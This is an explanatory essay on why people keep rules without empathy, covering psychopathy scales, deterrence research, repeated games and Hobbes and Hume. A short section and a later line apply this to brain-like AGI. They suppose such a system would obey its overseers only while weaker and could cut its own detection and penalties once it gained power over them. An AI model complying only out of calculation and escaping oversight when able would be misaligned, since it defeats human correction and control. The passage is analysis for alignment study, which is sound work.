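# Rule-following without empathy: how far prudence, reputation and fear of sanctions can be relied on

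## Psychopathic traits and two reasons for keeping rules

Two employees share a shop till, and in years of work neither has stolen from it. One leaves the money alone because a theft would hurt the colleagues on the shift by putting them all under suspicion. The other does so because the owner counts the till every night and would dismiss a thief. If the owner stops counting, the first employee still has a reason not to steal, but the second no longer does and may start taking money.

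Fear of the count is an example of prudential compliance, which means keeping a rule because one expects to lose more than one gains by breaking it. Concern for the colleagues is an example of internalised compliance, which means keeping a rule because one cares about it, or about the people it protects, even when nobody is watching. The loss expected in the prudential case may come from a sanction, which is any penalty, legal or informal, that others impose for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a prison term, retaliation or a damaged reputation.

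Most people probably keep most rules for both reasons at once, and a clean record can also come from habit or lack of opportunity. Nobody can tell from a record built up under steady supervision why someone kept the rules. We can tell the two employees apart only when the sanction changes. Economists call the employee who watches the count a "rational cheater". In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) looked for such people by varying how closely a firm monitored its call-centre staff. A significant fraction behaved as the rational-cheater model predicts.

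The difference matters most where concern for others seems to be weak or missing. A parole board may have to judge whether a prisoner with little empathy or guilt but a spotless recent record will keep behaving well once supervision weakens. Employers and developers of AI systems can face the same problem. Some of the evidence goes against the obvious hypothesis that people with little empathy or guilt behave well only because it benefits them.

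### Psychopathic traits and the PCL-R

Psychopathic traits are callousness, lack of guilt, manipulativeness, impulsivity and antisocial behaviour. Researchers have long disagreed over whether psychopathy is a separate category or the far end of a continuum (Ramos, Lomba and colleagues, 2026, *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women*). Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, judge that the data generally favour the continuum. If they are right, people have these traits in varying degrees, and "a psychopath" is someone above a cutoff that researchers chose.

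The modern concept owes much to the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in the 1940s described a personality with shallow feelings, no remorse and a charming, normal surface. Cleckley did not treat crime as the defining feature, and thought some people with this personality would never commit an offence. The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare later turned much of Cleckley's description into a rating scale, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). But Hare developed it with prisoners, and Sanz-García and colleagues point out that it gives more weight to criminality than Cleckley did. Three of its items concern juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's crimes.

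To score the PCL-R, a trained rater interviews the person, reads their files, and rates each of 20 items 0 (does not apply), 1 (applies to some extent) or 2 (applies), so totals range from 0 to 40. Eight items make up Factor 1, which covers interpersonal and emotional traits such as superficial charm, grandiosity, manipulation, shallow feeling, and a lack of empathy and guilt. Ten make up Factor 2, which covers an impulsive lifestyle and antisocial conduct. The other two items, on promiscuity and short marriages, belong to neither factor. Many researchers split Factor 1 into interpersonal and affective facets, and Factor 2 into lifestyle and antisocial facets.

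The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30. Some researchers use 25 for a high or "subclinical" level, and users of the German version treat 25 as the main threshold, as in *The Maltreatment–Aggression Link among Prosecuted Males*. Raters who work from files alone also tend to use 25, because file-based ratings come out slightly low for high scorers, according to *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*. In a meta-analysis of homicide offenders that Sanz-García and colleagues cite, lowering the cut-off from 30 to 25 raised the share who reached it from 27.8% to 34.4%.

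A PCL-R cut-off of 30 will miss a cold, charming, guiltless manipulator with no history of impulsive or antisocial conduct. Factor 1 can contribute at most 16 points, and the two items that belong to neither factor at most 4, so such a person cannot score above 20. Reaching 30 takes at least ten points from Factor 2. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) uses PCL-R scores for 804 men in American prisons. Among the 178 who scored 30 or more, the lowest Factor 2 score was 11. Radecki and colleagues classed men at 20 or below as low in psychopathy, yet at least one man in that group had 12 of the 16 possible points on Factor 1. Someone who lacks guilt and keeps the law out of pure calculation could well be classed as low too.

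The factor scores are therefore more informative than the total about why people keep rules. Radecki and colleagues also gave their 804 men a questionnaire on empathy. Men with higher Factor 1 scores reported less concern for people in trouble, after adjusting for their ability to take another person's point of view. Higher Factor 2 scores went with less perspective-taking but had no separate link to concern. Factor 1 is thus more closely related to the motive that the honest colleague at the till has and the rational cheater lacks. However, this is only a link between a rating and prisoners' reports of their own sympathy, and it does not show why any of them keeps a rule.

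*Predicting Institutional Violence* (Schmid, García-López and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement between raters of .87 in research settings, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Studies of ordinary practice have found anything from .45 to .92. A parole board that reads a score of 31 therefore cannot assume that a different rater would also have put the prisoner above 30.

### Reading a correlation, an odds ratio and an AUC

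Researchers usually use one of three statistics to express how strongly psychopathy scores are associated with conduct. Schmid and colleagues calculated all three for 114 men in a medium-security prison in Mexico City. They rated the men on the PCL-R and followed them for three months, during which 24 (21%) were physically violent.

Schmid and colleagues found a correlation of *r* = .31 between total PCL-R score and violence. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the measures have in common. The square of .31 is about .10, so PCL-R scores account for roughly a tenth of the variation in who was violent.

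An odds ratio compares odds, and the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. In the Mexican sample, 24 men were violent and 90 were not, so the odds were 24/90, or 0.27. The odds ratio was 1.17 per PCL-R point, which means that each extra point multiplies the odds by 1.17. For a man who starts at the average risk of 21%, one more point raises the odds to 0.31 and the probability to about 24%. Schmid and colleagues describe the 1.17 as a 17% rise in "likelihood", but the probability in this example rises by about 13%. Ten more points multiply the odds by 4.8 and raise the probability to about 56%. Multiplying the probability itself by 4.8 would give 101%, which is impossible.

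The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a score ranks people. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen violent man has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violent man, with ties counting as half. An AUC of .5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking. The 24 violent and 90 non-violent men form 2,160 possible pairs, and the AUC of .74 means that the violent man scored higher in about 1,600 of them. It does not mean that the PCL-R was right about 74% of the men, and it does not give any individual's risk. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from .63 to .85.

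None of these numbers depends on anyone being "a psychopath". The violent men in Mexico City averaged 17 points and the others 13, and only one man in the sample scored above 30.

### Questionnaires and the dark triad

The PCL-R requires a trained rater, a long interview and a case file, and most people outside prisons and clinics have no case file. Psychologists who study students or employees therefore rely mainly on questionnaires.

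The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale has 26 statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Sixteen form the primary psychopathy scale, which covers selfishness, callousness and manipulation. The other ten form the secondary psychopathy scale, which covers an impulsive and self-defeating lifestyle. One primary statement, "I feel justified in doing anything I can get away with to succeed" (as quoted in *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples*), comes close to defining the rational cheater. *Emotional expression recognition and attribution bias among sexual and violent offenders* reports that the two scales correlate moderately with PCL-R Factors 1 and 2. Some clinicians use "primary" and "secondary" for two types of person, the first emotionally detached and low in anxiety, the second volatile and distressed. On the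 Levenson scale, the terms refer to two sets of traits, and one respondent can score high on both.

The Psychopathic Personality Inventory is much longer, with 154 items in its revised form, and it defines psychopathy differently. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, explain that the inventory's model treats crime as a possible consequence of psychopathy, not as part of its definition. Seven of the eight subscales fall into two groups. Fearless Dominance combines social influence, fearlessness and immunity to stress, which are often useful qualities, and Self-Centered Impulsivity combines traits such as egocentricity and a failure to plan. The eighth subscale, Coldheartedness, belongs to neither group. A poised and fearless person can therefore score many points without being especially callous. The Fearless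 Dominance scale influenced the later triarchic model, which divides psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. A third common questionnaire, Hare's Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, follows the four facets of the PCL-R.

Psychologists often measure psychopathy in the general population alongside two related traits, narcissism (a grandiose and entitled view of oneself) and Machiavellianism (a cynical, calculating readiness to manipulate others). Together, the three are called the dark triad. On the face of it, Machiavellianism is the most likely of the three to lead people to follow rules out of prudence, since calculation is part of its definition. The impulsivity in psychopathy should make this less likely, because a sanction will not deter someone who does not think about it before acting.

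### Why a high-scoring student is not a high-scoring prisoner

A high score on the Levenson questionnaire means something quite different from a high score on the PCL-R. Levenson totals can run from 26 to 104, and researchers commonly count anything above 57 as high. A student who mildly disagrees with twenty of the statements and mildly agrees with the other six scores 58 (after the usual reversal of some items). Two of the student studies that Sanz-García and colleagues pooled in 2021 instead classed students as psychopathic if they scored 3 or more on at least eight of the sixteen primary statements. A student classed this way has agreed, perhaps only mildly, with at least half of a list of selfish opinions. A prisoner scores 30 on the PCL-R only if a trained rater, using an interview and a file, has given at least ten points for impulsive and antisocial conduct.

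This helps explain some odd prevalence figures. The 2021 review put psychopathy at 8.1% among university students but only 1.9% in community samples. Across the general population, the rate was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or its short version and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments. Among male prisoners in North America, the PCL-R figure is 15.7%. The student and prisoner figures don't show that students are half as psychopathic as prisoners, because they come largely from different instruments. The instrument may not be the whole explanation, since in a joint analysis the type of sample still mattered and the type of instrument narrowly missed statistical significance. But the student studies relied largely on questionnaires, and sixteen samples are too few to separate the two influences with confidence.

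The two methods also give different results for the same people. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of only .29 to .44 between questionnaire totals and PCL-R totals, mostly from correctional samples. Agreement is better for Factor 2 (.38 to .68) but poor for the Factor 1 traits, for which some studies found that the two methods shared less than 3% of their variation. The paper found no difference in how well the two methods predicted performance on emotion tasks. This offers little reassurance, because the comparison used just eight studies and neither method showed any association with the tasks. People with psychopathic traits have also proved better than others at faking a good impression on questionnaires, and a prisoner who hopes for parole has far more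 reason to try than an anonymous student.

A prison sentence does not imply a high score either. In *Predicting violent infractions in a Swiss state penitentiary*, Endrass, Rossegger and colleagues (2008) found a mean PCL-R score of only 12 among 113 violent and sex offenders, nearly half of whom were serving time for murder or manslaughter. The Mexican prisoners averaged 14 and the Americans in Radecki and colleagues' sample almost 23. Researchers also give prisoners questionnaires, such as the Levenson scale that Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021) used in *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*. Anyone comparing two findings therefore needs to check both the population and the instrument.

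Leaving aside the wrongly convicted, prison samples also exclude people who obey the law out of prudence, some of whom may be in the student sample. They include only people whom the threat of punishment failed to deter and whom the police caught. Prison studies can therefore make people with psychopathic traits look less responsive to sanctions than they are in general. Student studies risk the opposite error, since few participants are likely to have the severe traits that worry a parole board.

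### Brain-like AGI and prosocial drives

The question about the two employees also arises for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and plan by the main algorithms of the human brain. Steven Byrnes discusses it in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* and classes it as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that bring it reward. Programmers write the reward function, the code that determines what counts as reward. In humans, innate drives such as the pleasure of eating when hungry play that role. Some human drives are prosocial, meaning that they make the welfare or approval of others matter for its own sake. Byrnes proposes two of these: "Sympathy Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering, and "Approval Reward", which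 works the same way when the friend's feelings are about oneself. Programmers could leave both out. An AGI without them might still follow its overseers' rules for as long as they could shut it down or retrain it, but the question is whether it would cooperate only while it was weaker than they were.

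## Calculating when keeping the rules pays

The employee who watches the nightly count is weighing a gain against a risk. Suppose that a theft from the till brings a gain *g* if nobody detects it and a loss *L* if the owner does, and that the probability of detection is *p*. The loss is everything that detection costs the thief on balance, such as dismissal and a bad reference. A purely prudent employee, who cares about nothing else, steals when

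(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*.

The left side is the gain multiplied by the chance of keeping it, and the right side is the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it. The two are equal when *p* = *g*/(*g* + *L*), the break-even probability. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 400, it is 100/500, or 0.2. If the chance of detection is 0.3, stealing brings 70 in expected gains and 120 in expected losses, so the employee leaves the money alone. At 0.1 the figures are 90 and 40, and the same employee, with the same character, takes it.

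An employee who cares about the colleagues on the shift would also feel guilty about stealing, whether or not anyone found out. If that guilt is as bad as losing an amount *c*, stealing pays only if (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL* + *c*. When the chance of detection is 0.1, a theft is worth 50 on average before any guilt, so a *c* above 50 keeps this employee honest. A smaller *c* only lowers the chance of detection at which stealing stops paying. Someone with a *c* of 30 would steal at 0.1 but not at 0.15. A person who responds to a change in supervision may therefore still have a conscience.

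An owner who cannot detect more thefts might try to punish theft more heavily instead. Doubling the loss to 800 lowers the break-even probability only to 0.11, so at 0.1 the prudent employee still steals. Deterring the employee would take a loss of more than 900, or more than 9,900 if the chance of detection fell to 0.01. The employee also acts on their own estimate of *p*, so an owner who secretly stops counting the till loses nothing until the staff notice.

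### Becker's economic model of crime

In 1968 the American economist Gary Becker made a calculation of this kind the basis of a general theory of crime. Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Utility is the economist's word for how much an outcome is worth to someone. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

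EU = *p*U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)U(*Y*).

Here *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* is the income from the offence (including any thrill), *f* is the punishment converted into money, and U turns money into utility. In Becker's formula the offender keeps *Y* even if convicted, so a punishment of 500 corresponds to a net loss of 400 in the example of the till.

Becker held that some people become criminals "not because their basic motivation differs" but because their benefits and costs do, so a useful theory of crime could do without inherited traits or psychological inadequacies. But his model does not assume that everyone will cheat whenever it pays. The number of offences a person commits depends on the probability of conviction (*p*), the punishment (*f*) and a catch-all term (*u*). That term includes the person's willingness to do something illegal, so it can account for the cost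 of conscience.

In Becker's formula, deterrence also depends on attitudes to risk. An offence that brings 100 has an average return of zero whether the punishment is 500 with a one-in-five chance of conviction or 1,000 with a one-in-ten chance. Someone who dislikes risk will be deterred more by the rarer, heavier punishment, and someone who enjoys risk will be deterred less by it. Becker cited state-by-state crime figures in which offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment, and inferred that offenders on balance like risk.

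That inference depends on the offender keeping the proceeds even when caught. If detection also means forfeiting them, certainty can matter more than severity even to someone who is indifferent to risk. In the example of the till, where a detected employee loses the money, suppose such an employee is exactly at the break-even point. Raising *p* by a tenth lowers the average return from 0 to −10, while raising *L* by a tenth lowers it only to −8.

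In Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money on police and courts by catching very few of them and punishing those few very harshly. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

Research on deterrence gives little support to that policy. Daniel Nagin, who co-wrote the call-centre study, reviews the evidence in *Deterrence* and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He puts little weight on the early comparisons of American states, because crime rates and punishments influence each other and those studies could not separate cause from effect. The figures Becker cited are open to the same objection.

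Nagin finds five studies of imprisonment convincing. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue court fines. In California, people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with only one such conviction. The other three studies found no deterrent effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent influence on gun homicides. Young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less on turning 18, when they came under the harsher adult courts. In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult jurisdiction raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

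The evidence on policing is more consistent. In September 1944, German occupying forces arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes, which depend heavily on whether police are visible, rose sharply, while fraud changed less. When police in Cincinnati cut back on arrests after a riot and a federal investigation, crime rose substantially. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, roughly doubling patrols at high-crime spots reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. The Danish case is the closest to a natural test of what happens when supervision disappears. It suggests some Danes had been obeying the law out of prudence, though we cannot tell from crime rates how many, or whether they had psychopathic traits.

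If people made the calculation above, they should respond to severity as well. One explanation for a weak response, which Nagin favours, is that much of the loss comes from arrest itself, through the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing. Suppose that arrest accounts for 300 of the 400 and the sentence for only 100. Doubling the sentence then raises the total loss to 500 and lowers the break-even probability only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.17. On this account, people who don't care what friends and family think should have less to fear from arrest, although they can still lose a job. People may also give little weight to the later years of a long sentence.

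The calculation also depends on what people believe about punishment. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment first among the influences on compliance, its speed second and its severity last. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, object that researchers usually study one of these dimensions alone, although every punishment has all three. Severity may have almost no effect when detection is unlikely and more when it is likely, as the inequality implies. They think it is still unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters. Van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero (2025), in *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime*, count thirteen ways punishment can affect offending, eight of which increase it, and find mixed evidence on many of them. A parole board can be fairly confident that visible supervision matters on average, but it has much less reason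 to think that a harsher threat will make up for weaker supervision.

### Repeated dealings and the value of the future

Much rule-keeping is between people who expect to meet again and can punish each other's bad conduct without police or courts. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect (take the selfish option). If both cooperate, each receives *R*, the reward. If both defect, each receives *P*, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives *T*, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator receives *S*, the sucker's payoff. The payoffs rank *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, so in a single game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

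Now let the game repeat, and suppose that the partner plays "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player gives to a payoff one round away compared with the same payoff now. It combines the chance that there will be another round with the player's patience. Cooperating throughout is worth

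*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

Defecting now brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth

*T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when *R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

*Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (Balbuena, Kolla and Logan, 2026) used payoffs of 5, 2.5, 1 and 0 with Canadian students, which gives a threshold of 2.5/4, or 0.625. A player who defects gains 2.5 once and then loses 1.5 in every later round, so a patient player should cooperate only if they expect at least 1.67 more rounds on average. Balafoutas and colleagues used payoffs of 9, 7, 3 and 1 with Greek prisoners, which gives a threshold of 2/6, or one third. Defecting in this game gains only 2 and loses 4 in each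 later round, so an average of half a round more is enough to justify cooperating. The same prudent person could therefore defect in the first game and cooperate in the second while caring equally about the partner in both.

Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Friedman and Oprea (2012) point out in *A Continuous Dilemma* that patient players can just as easily settle into permanent defection, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Real players also depart from the calculation. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022) note that people sometimes cooperate in a game played only once, where defection pays, and sometimes cooperate too little when the game has no fixed end.

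### A known last round

Prudential cooperation ought to collapse entirely when both players know which round is the last. If they know they will play exactly 40 rounds, both defect in round 40, because there is no future cooperation to protect. Nothing they do in round 39 can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to round 38 and every round before it. This reasoning is called backward induction. According to Friedman and Oprea, the mathematician John Nash seems to have been the first to see the result.

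The argument holds only if both players are purely self-interested, know this about each other, and follow the reasoning through all 40 steps. If one player thinks the other may be a sincere cooperator who will retaliate when betrayed, that player can do better by cooperating for most of the game and defecting near the end. A prudent player with a trusting partner might therefore behave well for a long time before a known end date.

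### Reputation with third parties

After the last round with one partner, a player will usually deal with others. If they hear about a betrayal and refuse to cooperate with the betrayer, later losses can again outweigh the gain from defecting. With the payoffs of 5, 2.5, 1 and 0, defecting against a partner who cooperates in the final round gains 2.5 more than cooperating would. If every later partner learns of it and defects in return, the player loses 1.5 in each later dealing, so an expected two later dealings are enough to make cooperating the better choice. If the news has only an even chance of getting out, four are needed. The player must also not know which dealing will be the last, or cooperation will unravel as before.

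Experiments suggest that publicity influences people in general. FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018), in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, review studies in which the threat of exposure led people to make fairer offers when dividing money. They also describe third parties who gave up some of their own money to punish unfairness between strangers.

Concern for reputation doesn't always restrain people, however, because they can do without some people's good opinion. Pigden's *A 'Sensible Knave'?* illustrates this with Jane Austen's novels, where wealth and rank often protect people from the effects of treating others badly. In a society with strong class divisions, someone can be decent to equals and superiors, exploit inferiors, and keep the trust of everyone who matters to them. Similarly, an employer who hears only from a candidate's former managers may not learn that the candidate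 mistreated subordinates.

### Hobbes's Foole and Hume's sensible knave

Philosophers were arguing about the purely prudent person long before economists wrote down the inequality. In "Of Other Laws of Nature", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that people must keep their covenants, or agreements, once some power can punish a breach by more than the breaker gains. He imagines a "Foole" who says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole admits that covenants exist and that people call breaking them unjust. But he thinks everyone has to look after their own interests, so he sees nothing unreasonable in breaking a covenant when it pays, especially if the gain is large enough to put the breaker beyond other people's power. One example is an heir who kills the king and so becomes the person nobody can punish.

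Hobbes replies that we should judge an act by what a person could expect from it. If it was likely to end in ruin, a lucky outcome does not make it wise. He adds that nobody can survive without allies where there is no common power to keep order. Someone who openly thinks it reasonable to deceive allies can join a group, or stay in it, only through the others' mistake, and it would be foolish to stake one's life on that. An attempt to seize a throne will probably fail, and if it succeeds, others will learn from it to try the same.

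These replies amount to the claim that *L* is enormous and *p* is never safely close to zero. They are strong where exclusion from the group means death. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 100,000, the break-even value of *p* is only about 0.001. They are weaker against someone who says nothing and cheats rarely, because other people's mistakes are sometimes predictable. An employee who has seen the owner leave the till uncounted for a year has good evidence that it will go uncounted tonight. Hobbes and the Foole both start from self-interest, and *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* describes the line between their views as very fine.

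In the same chapter, Hobbes says that an unrighteous man who refrains from a wrong out of fear is still unrighteous, because his will is guided "by the apparent benefit of what he is to do". This resembles the distinction between internalised and prudential compliance.

A century later, in the *Conclusion* to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described a more careful cheat. He conceded that honesty may not always serve a person's interests in matters of property and promises. A "sensible knave" might think that a particular dishonest act will add a good deal to his fortune without doing society much harm. He "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". Unlike Hobbes's usurper, the knave needs a working society and has strong reason to keep most of its rules.

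Hume admits that it will be hard to satisfy anyone who thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer. A man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost an important motive to virtue, and we can expect him to act accordingly. Hume offers everyone else peace of mind and the satisfaction of looking back on their own conduct, which even a knave who is never caught has given up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". He also observes that knaves often fail by their own standards. They mean to cheat moderately and in secret, but they give in to a tempting chance and lose their reputation for good.

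The appeal to peace of mind works only on people whose conscience would already trouble them. Pigden concludes that Hume's real answer to the knave is "none at all", though *Hume's Ethics* (2023) treats the matter as debatable. The point about temptation is more useful here, since it applies even to someone with no conscience. But it is a claim about self-control, and as Pigden says, the failures of overconfident knaves do not show that cautious ones fail too. In an essay on Parliament, Hume advised designing government as if every man were a knave, while believing that most are not.

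### Changes that should end prudential compliance

An institution designed for knaves works only while its incentives hold. The table shows four changes, calculated from the figures above, after which a purely prudent agent should stop keeping the rule. The third row assumes an agent who values the next round as much as the present one.

| Change | Starting figures | The agent should stop complying when |
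|---|---|---|
| Detection becomes less likely | *g* = 100, *L* = 400 | *p* falls below 0.2 |
| The sanction becomes lighter | *g* = 100, *p* = 0.3 | *L* falls below about 233 |
| The partner may be leaving | payoffs 5, 2.5, 1, 0 | the chance of another round falls below 0.625 |
| The agent's own horizon is short | the same payoffs, and a 0.9 chance of another round | the agent values the next round at less than about 0.69 of the present one |

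A larger temptation has the same effect. With a loss of 400 and a 0.3 chance of detection, the employee who leaves 100 in the till should take anything above about 171. Several of these changes can happen at once. When parole ends, for example, a former prisoner faces fewer checks and a lighter penalty for breaking a curfew. An agent that gains power over its overseers may be able to lower *p* and *L* for itself.

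## Checking whether the threat of punishment influences the person

The table is based on the assumption that people know what they would lose by breaking a rule and act on that knowledge. They can do this only if they notice threats, learn which conduct leads to punishment, and give enough weight to losses and rewards weeks or months away. Many psychologists think people with strong psychopathic traits do at least one of these things badly. If so, a threat that ought to deter them may fail, and when they do behave well, it may not be because they fear punishment.

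### Noticing the threat

In a 1957 study that still shapes this research, the psychologist David Lykken compared people who fitted Cleckley's description of a psychopath with people who did not. A buzzer warned of an electric shock, and Lykken recorded electrodermal activity, the small electrical changes in the skin that come with sweating. The psychopathic group reacted less while waiting for the shock. Lykken proposed that psychopaths fail to become anxious about coming punishment. According to the Society for Psychophysiological Research's *SPR Award, 1998*, Hare and others have replicated the weak skin response many times.

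In one of his own experiments, Hare told 20 people that they would receive a shock when the number 8 appeared in a sequence running from 1 to 12. Ten of them had high scores on the Psychopathic Deviate scale, part of a long personality questionnaire, and ten had low scores. As the 8 approached, the low scorers' skin response began earlier, rose faster and went higher than the high scorers'. Both groups knew when the shock was coming, so a lack of information doesn't explain the difference. The threat seems to have affected the high scorers less, and only when it was close.

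*Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (2025) describes most later studies as supporting Lykken. But some researchers think the weak reaction comes from inattention rather than a lack of fear. If they are right, a threat might still work when someone points it out at the right moment.

A weak skin response doesn't prove that a person has missed the threat, either. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* (2022) compared 15 violent offenders with 18 other men. The men learned that certain cues went with something unpleasant, then saw those cues while doing a separate task. Such cues tend to make people hold back. The offenders as a group held back about as much as the other men. Men with higher psychopathy scores held back less, even though their amygdala, a brain region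 involved in reactions to threat, responded more strongly to the cues. They had apparently registered the threat, but it had less effect on what they did. The small meta-analysis by Eisenbarth and colleagues found no association between psychopathy scores and performance on emotion tasks, which is another reason to doubt that people with these traits simply fail to notice threats.

### Learning from shocks, disapproval and fines

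Lykken also built a maze from the parts of a pinball machine. At each of its 20 steps, the player had four choices. One took the player forward, and one of the three wrong choices gave a shock. The psychopathic participants learned the route as quickly as the controls but were worse at avoiding the shocks. Psychologists call this a deficit in passive avoidance, which means learning to hold back from an action that brings punishment. However, a player could get through the maze without learning which mistakes gave shocks. The psychopathic group may have been unable to learn this, or may not have minded the shocks enough to try.

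*Autonomic Responsivity During Passive Avoidance in Incarcerated Psychopaths* (Arnett, Howland and colleagues, 1993) describes a version of the maze that Schmauk ran in 1970. For a certain wrong choice, some participants received a shock, some heard the experimenter say "wrong", and others lost money. Psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety were significantly worse than controls at avoiding the shock and the disapproval, but not at avoiding the loss of money. Their skin responses before a risky choice were also lower than the controls' when they risked a shock or disapproval, but not when they risked losing money.

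If this result holds outside the laboratory, a fine could restrain someone who doesn't care about a reprimand. But Arnett and colleagues point out weaknesses in the study. Schmauk selected the psychopathic prisoners with the same questionnaire scale that Hare had used, and its validity among offenders is questionable. The controls were not prisoners, and small sums may matter more to a prisoner than to a free person, which could help explain why the fine worked.

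### Punishment that competes with a reward

Later research showed that losing money does not always teach psychopathic offenders to hold back. In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, Newman and Kosson (1986) tested 60 white male prisoners, grouped by their scores on an earlier version of the PCL-R. The men had to learn when to press a button and when to leave it alone. When they could both win and lose money, the psychopathic men pressed significantly more often than the others when they should have held back. When they could only lose money, the two groups did equally well.

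This is probably the most useful of the classic findings for an assessor. The psychopathic men could learn to avoid a fine, but they did it less well when they were also trying to win something. Most real temptations, such as stealing from a till, also combine a possible gain with a risk of punishment.

Arnett and colleagues used a similar but slower task. Their 63 prisoners started with a dollar and saw one three-digit number at a time. Pressing a button won ten cents for four of the numbers and lost ten cents for another four. Trials were followed by a gap of 8 to 14 seconds so that the researchers could record heart rate and skin response. The men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R showed somewhat weaker bodily reactions to losing money than the men who scored 22 or less, though these differences were statistically marginal. Yet the high scorers learned to avoid the losing numbers just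 as well, even though the task also offered rewards.

The slower pace may explain this. Arnett and colleagues cite earlier work in which a forced five-second pause eliminated impulsive responding among psychopathic prisoners. But they did not run a fast version of their own task, so they could not confirm that the slower pace made the difference.

Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, pooled 94 samples with 7,340 people to test a broader version of the idea, that people with psychopathic traits have trouble changing course once they are set on a response. They found a correlation of .20, so psychopathy scores account for about 4% of the variation in performance. There were signs of publication bias, so studies with weak results may have gone unpublished and the true correlation could be lower. *Psychopathy and response inhibition* (2022), a meta-analysis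 of 17 studies with 1,394 people, looked at tasks in which people must withhold or stop a response. It found a correlation of −.14 between psychopathy and the ability to hold back, or about 2% of the variation. With links this weak, many people with high psychopathy scores will do as well on these tasks as people with low ones, so a parole board can't conclude from a PCL-R score alone that a prisoner will ignore a threat.

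### Brain scans during punishment

Gregory, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *Punishment and psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 50 men while they learned from gains and losses. Of these, 32 were violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder (a diagnosis for people who persistently break rules and disregard others); 12 of them had a PCL-R score of at least 25, and 20 scored lower. The other 18 men were non-offenders. On each trial, a man chose one of two pictures and won or lost 100 points. The feedback was always accurate for some pairs and misleading a fifth of the time for others. After 20 or 25 trials, the winning picture became the losing one, and the men had to notice and switch.

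The groups did not differ significantly in errors or speed, before or after the switch, but their brain scans did differ. When the men with psychopathy made a punished error after the switch, the posterior cingulate cortex and anterior insula, which help to register unexpected outcomes, were more active than in the other offenders. Gregory and colleagues concluded that these men were sensitive to punishment and used it to change their choices, although their brains processed it unusually. The error counts do not support the headline Healio gave the research, *Few violent offenders with psychopathy learn from punishment* (2015).

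The men may still have had a learning problem despite the equal error rates. The researchers had chosen a version of the task that keeps performance similar across groups by giving more frequent and more consistent feedback. Studies with harder versions had found that psychopathic men were slow to adjust. Twelve men are also too few to rule out a modest difference. The safest conclusion is that violent men with psychopathy can learn from punishment when it is immediate and reliable, but most crimes are not punished that way.

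Slowness to adjust could also mislead an assessor in the opposite direction. Someone who is slow to notice that consequences have changed might keep following a rule for a while after supervision ends, and so look as if they had internalised it. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to read too much into good conduct in the first few weeks without supervision.

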